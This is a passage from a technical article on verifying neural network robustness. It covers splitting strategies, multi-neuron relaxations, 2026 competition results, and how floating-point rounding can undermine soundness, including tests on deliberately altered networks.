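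If the neuron is in a deeper layer, back-substitution adds the β term when it reaches that layer and then carries it back to the inputs. Each split adds one β, which the verifier tunes by gradient steps together with α-CROWN's slopes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework and starts each new case from the tuned values of the case it was split from, so a few steps are enough.

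### Few inputs or many

Input splitting works well on networks with few inputs. Each part is still a box, so concretizing needs no extra conditions, and one cut can narrow the ranges of all the neurons at once. Input splitting gets slow when there are many inputs. If 784 pixels contribute equally to the width of a bound on an affine function, halving one pixel's range removes only 1/1,568 of that width. With neuron splitting, the number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons instead, and each split removes one neuron's entire relaxation error.

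Experiments support this. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by up to 1, and 721 when it could change by up to 2. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal always ran out of time on digit classifiers when the limit was 5 or more. They also compared Neurify with a version of ReluVal that used the same linear relaxation but split input ranges. Within 600 seconds per image, Neurify settled up to 65% more cases.

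They measured the effect of neuron splitting most directly on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images for each perturbation size:

| Largest change per pixel | Undecided with relaxation alone | Undecided with neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

Splitting helps a lot at a perturbation size of 5 and much less at 10. The improvement at 25 probably comes from finding violations, which is easier when the box is large. Across all perturbation sizes tested on this network, Neurify proved 91 cases and found violations in 476.

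Neuron splitting also has limits on larger networks. Neurify was used to check whether a driving network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs could change its steering angle by 30 degrees or more. With an hour per image, Neurify ruled this out for five of ten images when each pixel could change by 1, and for one of ten when each pixel could change by 2.

### Relations among several neurons

Some overestimation disappears only after many splits. For the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the earlier examples, with both inputs in [−1, 1], h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, but the upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3. Tuning the slopes doesn't help, because it only changes the lower lines.

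Splitting the first neuron doesn't help either. If it is active, the sum is at most

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

which still equals 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, an input that belongs to this case. Only when we also split the second neuron does the bound fall to 2. The proof then has three cases: the first neuron is inactive, both are active, or only the first is active. Now suppose a network adds up k such pairs, each with its own two inputs. The exact maximum is 2k, and proving it by splitting neurons takes 3ᵏ cases. Ten pairs take 59,049.

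A single inequality for each pair removes the need to split:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

We can check the inequality in each of the four combinations of states. If both neurons are active, it becomes 2x₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, which holds because x₁ ≤ 1. If only the first is active, it reduces to x₂ ≤ 1, and if only the second is, to −x₂ ≤ 1. If both are inactive, it becomes 0 ≤ x₁ + 1. The largest value of the right-hand side is 2, so the bound is exact. Checking the inequality also involves cases, but only four per pair, and they don't multiply with the cases of other pairs.

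No method that encloses each ReLU separately can find this inequality, because it describes how two neurons vary together. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit on one-neuron relaxations the convex relaxation barrier. The obvious remedy is to look for joint inequalities, but a layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs, and each larger group needs many more inequalities. In Shmuel and Katz's scheme, a neuron can enter an inequality with coefficient −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

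Their method therefore looks for joint inequalities among only two or three neurons at a time:

1. Bound the network with DeepPoly.
2. Give each unstable neuron a score that estimates how much a split would tighten the output bound, and choose the highest-scoring two or three in one layer.
3. For each combination of coefficients, find an offset that makes the inequality valid. The method computes an offset for every combination of neuron states and keeps the loosest.
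4. Add the inequalities to a linear program and tighten the bounds on all neurons.
5. Repeat up to ten times.

The scoring rule in step 2 is adapted from a rule for choosing which neuron to split. The earlier rule estimates, with little computation, the output bound after each possible split and picks the most promising one. Shmuel and Katz reason that a neuron worth splitting is also a good candidate for a joint inequality. On their small worked example, DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], and the joint inequalities tighten this to [0.1, 26.1], which proves that the output is never negative.

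They added the method to Marabou, a solver-based verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, with almost four hours per query. They used joint inequalities only before the first split, because recomputing them in every case would take too long. For comparison, they also generated inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | A few joint inequalities | Joint inequalities for nearly all neurons |
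|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Using a few inequalities solved more queries overall than either alternative, but 65 of the 99 additional queries come from a single network. On the network with products and softmax, the version that needs more computation solved every query, so it isn't always too slow. None of the six networks is an ordinary ReLU network (a leaky ReLU scales negative values down instead of replacing them with zero), so the gain on ordinary ones may differ.

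Joint inequalities are a type of cutting plane. A cutting plane is an extra linear condition that all real inputs satisfy but that excludes some of the impossible combinations a relaxation allows. Another verifier, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from its branch-and-bound search. In Chiu and colleagues' experiments, it certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on any of 14 networks. Those experiments used round input regions, where most of the looseness may have a different cause.

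### Keeping the shape of the region

Chiu and colleagues study perturbations in which the squares of the changes add up to at most ρ², so the input region is a ball instead of a box. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a digit image. An affine layer turns the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and enclosing that in an upright box loosens the bounds further, as replacing the thin parallelogram with a rectangle did in the steering example.

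An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, encloses the tilted ellipsoid in an upright one. Affine-image propagation keeps the tilted shape, storing it as the image of the previous layer's region under Wx + b. It then looks for a linear expression in all the layer's inputs that stays below the weighted sum of the ReLU outputs throughout this region. This bound only has to hold for combinations of values in the region, so it can be tighter than a sum of separate lines. Finding the best bound would require a large semidefinite program, a matrix optimization problem that is much slower to solve than a linear program. Chiu and colleagues replace the program's main constraint with a stricter condition on the sizes of the matrix entries, which a graphics processor can check quickly.

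The table gives certified accuracy on five networks whose training did not limit how fast the output can change. The last column is an upper limit on certified accuracy, because attacks succeed on all the other images.

| Network | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine images | Affine images with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 29.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
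| Digits, adversarial training | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 24% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

β-CROWN and BICCOS could split neurons for up to 150 seconds per image, but affine images without any splitting certified far more, in 4 to 25 seconds on average. Here a tighter bound for one case was worth more than looser bounds for many. Chiu and colleagues extend the theory to other regions, including boxes, but report experiments only for balls. Boxes lose less when a method encloses them in intervals, so there is less to gain.

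### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition compared thirteen tools on 3,373 instances in 24 main benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools again combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and settled 3,108 instances. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, came third with 1,814 points.

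Two weaker entries are useful for comparing the basic techniques. Agate, an early version of a new tool, uses plain intervals and splits the input box. SuperSimple, which one of the organizers wrote as a baseline, uses CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits. The table shows how many properties each tool proved. None of the thirteen tools proved more properties on these benchmarks than α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
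|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers compared with a linear function | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Image classifiers ("cora") | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| Malware classifiers | About 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

On ACAS Xu, Agate, which uses plain intervals with splitting, proved more than much tighter bounds did without splitting. But it was slow, taking 97, 51 and 38 seconds on three instances that α,β-CROWN settled in about 1.6 seconds each. On the image and malware classifiers, Agate proved nothing, as we would expect with so many inputs, and bounds without splitting did almost as well as the winner.

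Plain intervals can be impractical even when a network has few inputs, as with the controllers. Agate did not prove the property for any of the controllers, probably because the property concerns the difference between a network's output and a linear function of the same inputs. Plain intervals lose the most precision on this kind of subtraction.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each technique, because Agate and α,β-CROWN ran on GPUs and SuperSimple on a CPU, and no entry used plain intervals without splitting or CROWN with input splitting alone. On the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, SuperSimple proved no properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139, and we can't tell how much of that gap comes from splitting and how much from the hardware. Agate's total score of zero is also misleading. A bug spoiled its counterexamples, and it lost 150 points for each invalid one,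 while a correct answer earned 10. On ACAS Xu it submitted 46 invalid counterexamples, and 47 instances had real violations, so it may well have found nearly all of them. The bug affected only counterexamples, so Agate's counts of proved properties are still informative.

Across all the main benchmarks, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. So a simple attack can find most of the violations, and the more elaborate methods mainly add proofs.

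The high overall scores partly reflect easy benchmarks. One new set, deliberately chosen to cover a range of difficulties, contains 60 robustness questions about networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 18 of them in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 27 of the 60 cases and found violations in 11. Vibecheck proved robustness in 22, PyRAT in 6 and SuperSimple in none.

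## Do the bounds hold for the network as it runs on a computer?

The bounds described so far are for a function on the real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of binary digits and round off the rest. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Double precision (64 bits) keeps 53, or about sixteen. Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. Rounding in the verifier can move a bound inward, so that the computed interval no longer contains the exact range. The deployed network also rounds, so it can return a value outside bounds that are correct for the real-number function.

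### Rounding inside the verifier

Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002] on a computer that keeps seven decimal places. Rounding to the nearest value turns this interval into [0, 0]. If the next layer multiplies by 1,000, the correct interval is [0.00001, 0.00002], but the verifier still has [0, 0], which contains none of the true values. Single precision can store 0.00000001 accurately, but the value is lost when the computer adds it to 1, because the sum needs more digits than the format has.

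Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. The interval in the example becomes [0, 0.0000001], and after the multiplication it is [0, 0.0001], which is ten times as wide as the correct interval but sound. ReluVal rounds every new interval and symbolic interval outward, using 32-bit numbers, and Wang and colleagues found this precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks. They also report that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were not real violations, which they attribute to rounding.

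The coefficients of a symbolic expression need the same care, and rounding them all up doesn't always give a valid upper expression. For example, the exact upper expression might be x/3, with x in [−1, 1], on a computer that keeps three decimal places. Rounding the coefficient up to 0.334 makes the expression too low at x = −1, because −0.334 is below −1/3, while rounding it down to 0.333 makes the expression too low at x = 1. The verifier can instead use 0.333 and add enough to the constant to cover the error, which gives 0.333x + 0.001. It can also store the coefficient as the interval [0.333, 0.334] and, when it concretizes, use whichever end gives the larger upper bound.

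A verifier that relies on an optimization solver also depends on the solver's rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested several verifiers on a network that Bánhelyi, Jelasity and others had designed for an earlier paper to trigger numerical errors in solvers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly wrongly certified images on this network, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN did not.

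According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition tool ACT looks for such mistakes by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with its bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but a finite number of samples can't show that there are none.

### Algebra that floating-point numbers do not obey

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would remove its own rounding errors, but not those of the deployed network, which depend on the order of operations and the number format. Double precision can't represent odd whole numbers above 2⁵³, and the usual rounding rule turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Similarly, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

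Symbolic interval analysis collects like terms, so it simplifies x + 1 − x to 1 and gives the bound [1, 1] for x = 2⁵³. Outward rounding doesn't widen this bound, because the computer can represent 1 exactly. But a program that evaluates the original expression from left to right returns 0, which is outside the bound. Plain interval propagation with outward rounding puts 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives [0, 2], a looser bound that contains the program's output.

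The effect also occurs with numbers of ordinary size, but it is tiny. In double precision, 3x − 2x at x = 0.1 gives about 0.10000000000000003. If x ranges over [0, 0.1], the simplified expression, x, has an upper bound of 0.1, which the computed value slightly exceeds.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if the properties it proves hold for the real-number function. They call it practically sound if those properties hold for every output the deployed network can return in a given environment. The environment includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software and the order of additions. Parallel hardware can change this order between runs, so a practically sound verifier may have to cover several possible outputs for one input.

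Their proofs use sums of constants because networks contain sums, so problems with sums also arise in networks. Plain interval propagation with outward rounding is practically sound if it performs operations in the same order and number format as the deployed network. At each addition, the verifier rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up, so the network's rounded result can't fall outside them.

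The guarantee can fail if the verifier and the computer running the network add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ in double precision. Both additions are exact, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time, each sum rounds back to 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

A verifier could cover every order of addition by computing its lower bound in the order that gives the smallest result and its upper bound in the order that gives the largest. But sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find these orders. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general.

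Symbolic methods have the same weakness. A sum of constants has no input terms to collect, so DeepPoly and CROWN evaluate it with interval arithmetic in their own order. Zonotope methods such as DeepZ add an allowance for rounding at each step, but the allowance can be too small. If a computer starts from 2⁵³ and adds nine 1s one at a time, it rounds away each 1 and returns 2⁵³, and the zonotope's lower bound can be higher than that.

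### Tests on altered networks

These examples use extreme numbers, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. But someone who controls the weights can make a network behave normally in one computing environment and badly in another. Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its accuracy was 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another altered version switched between the same two accuracies on a GPU when they changed the batch size from one to ten.

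Eight verifiers ran in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration passed a test if it certified none of the images.

| What the altered behaviour depends on | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder test | 4 of 10 |
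| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 10 |

DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refinements passed the harder test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, saying that wider intervals or a different order of additions may have covered the bad output.

Most verifiers try to bound the real-number function, and not all of the failures show that a verifier was wrong about that function. The hardest test is partly hypothetical, since none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the altered behaviour. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is hard to list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

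### How much rounding matters on ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the network. The certifier computes a constant L that limits how fast the margin between two classes can change, and certifies an image if the margin is greater than L times the perturbation size. It doesn't propagate bounds through the layers.

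On three normally trained image classifiers in single precision, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images found none at the standard perturbation sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters when the margin is large. This certifier's overestimation leaves room for rounding errors. A verifier with tighter bounds leaves less room, so it might give a different result.

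Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard size were false. For the other two classifiers, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. The certifier couldn't detect the alteration because it hardly changed the network's real-number function.

### Remedies and their costs

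One remedy is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point. Additions are then exact unless a result is too large for the format, so their order doesn't matter, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible way to achieve practical soundness. But engineers must first convert the network, which changes its weights and may reduce its accuracy.

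A verifier can also model the deployed network's exact order of operations, number format and rounding rule. This works if the environment always uses the same order, but a new library, processor or batch size may change the order and invalidate the proof. This approach also conflicts with collecting like terms, which replaces the network's operations with different ones, so a symbolic method would have to bound the resulting rounding difference separately.

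The third option is a wider safety margin. If a computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. This limit holds for every order of addition. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ it is just over 2, which covers the result that the interval missed. For a neuron that adds 50 products and a bias in single precision, it is about three millionths of the sum of the absolute values. The products have small rounding errors of their own, which need a further allowance.

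Positive and negative terms don't cancel in this limit. If a verifier carries the errors forward using absolute values, they grow from layer to layer as plain interval widths do, although they start very small.

Murray's new certifier uses a margin of this kind. It requires the margin between classes to exceed the sum of L times the perturbation size and a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the region. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The extra requirement reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a double-precision run before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the experiments used a separate Python implementation that has no such proof.

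Allowing for rounding can weaken the results much more in bound propagation. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. In single precision, GPUPoly could certify almost nothing on four of five image classifiers because of its own allowance for rounding.

### Tolerances in the 2026 competition

The organizers of the 2026 competition had to decide when to accept a counterexample that rounding puts close to the limit. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample that existed only under the relaxed constraints, and both answers could count as correct.

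In 2026, the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organizers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing neural networks, on a CPU. They then scored the result as follows:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the tool got full points, and any tool that had claimed a proof got a penalty.
- If the output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool got full points, but tools that had claimed a proof got no penalty.
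- Otherwise, the counterexample was invalid and the tool got a penalty.

If a counterexample needs an output of at least 20, an output of 19.99995 still earns full points, but a tool that proved the output stays below 20 also keeps its points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed program also rounds, so a case very close to the limit could come out differently on another system. In principle, a tool could get a penalty for a proof that is correct for the real-number function if rounding pushes the reference output over the limit.

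The competition also included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 properties for two networks. Its designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, to catch verifiers that claim to have proved false properties. In the results, 45 properties were false, 14 held and one remained unsettled.

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
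| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties were on false properties. α,β-CROWN's penalty was on the unsettled property, so it probably came from an invalid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues don't say what caused any of these errors, and programming mistakes are as plausible as rounding. CORA and SuperSimple found no violations but avoided penalties, because an answer of "unknown" can't be wrong. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped its tool find the hidden counterexamples.

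A tool that finds a violation must submit an input that others can run, but it submits no comparable evidence when it claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would let an independent checker catch a verifier's bugs and rounding errors, but they would cover the deployed network only if they also accounted for that network's rounding.
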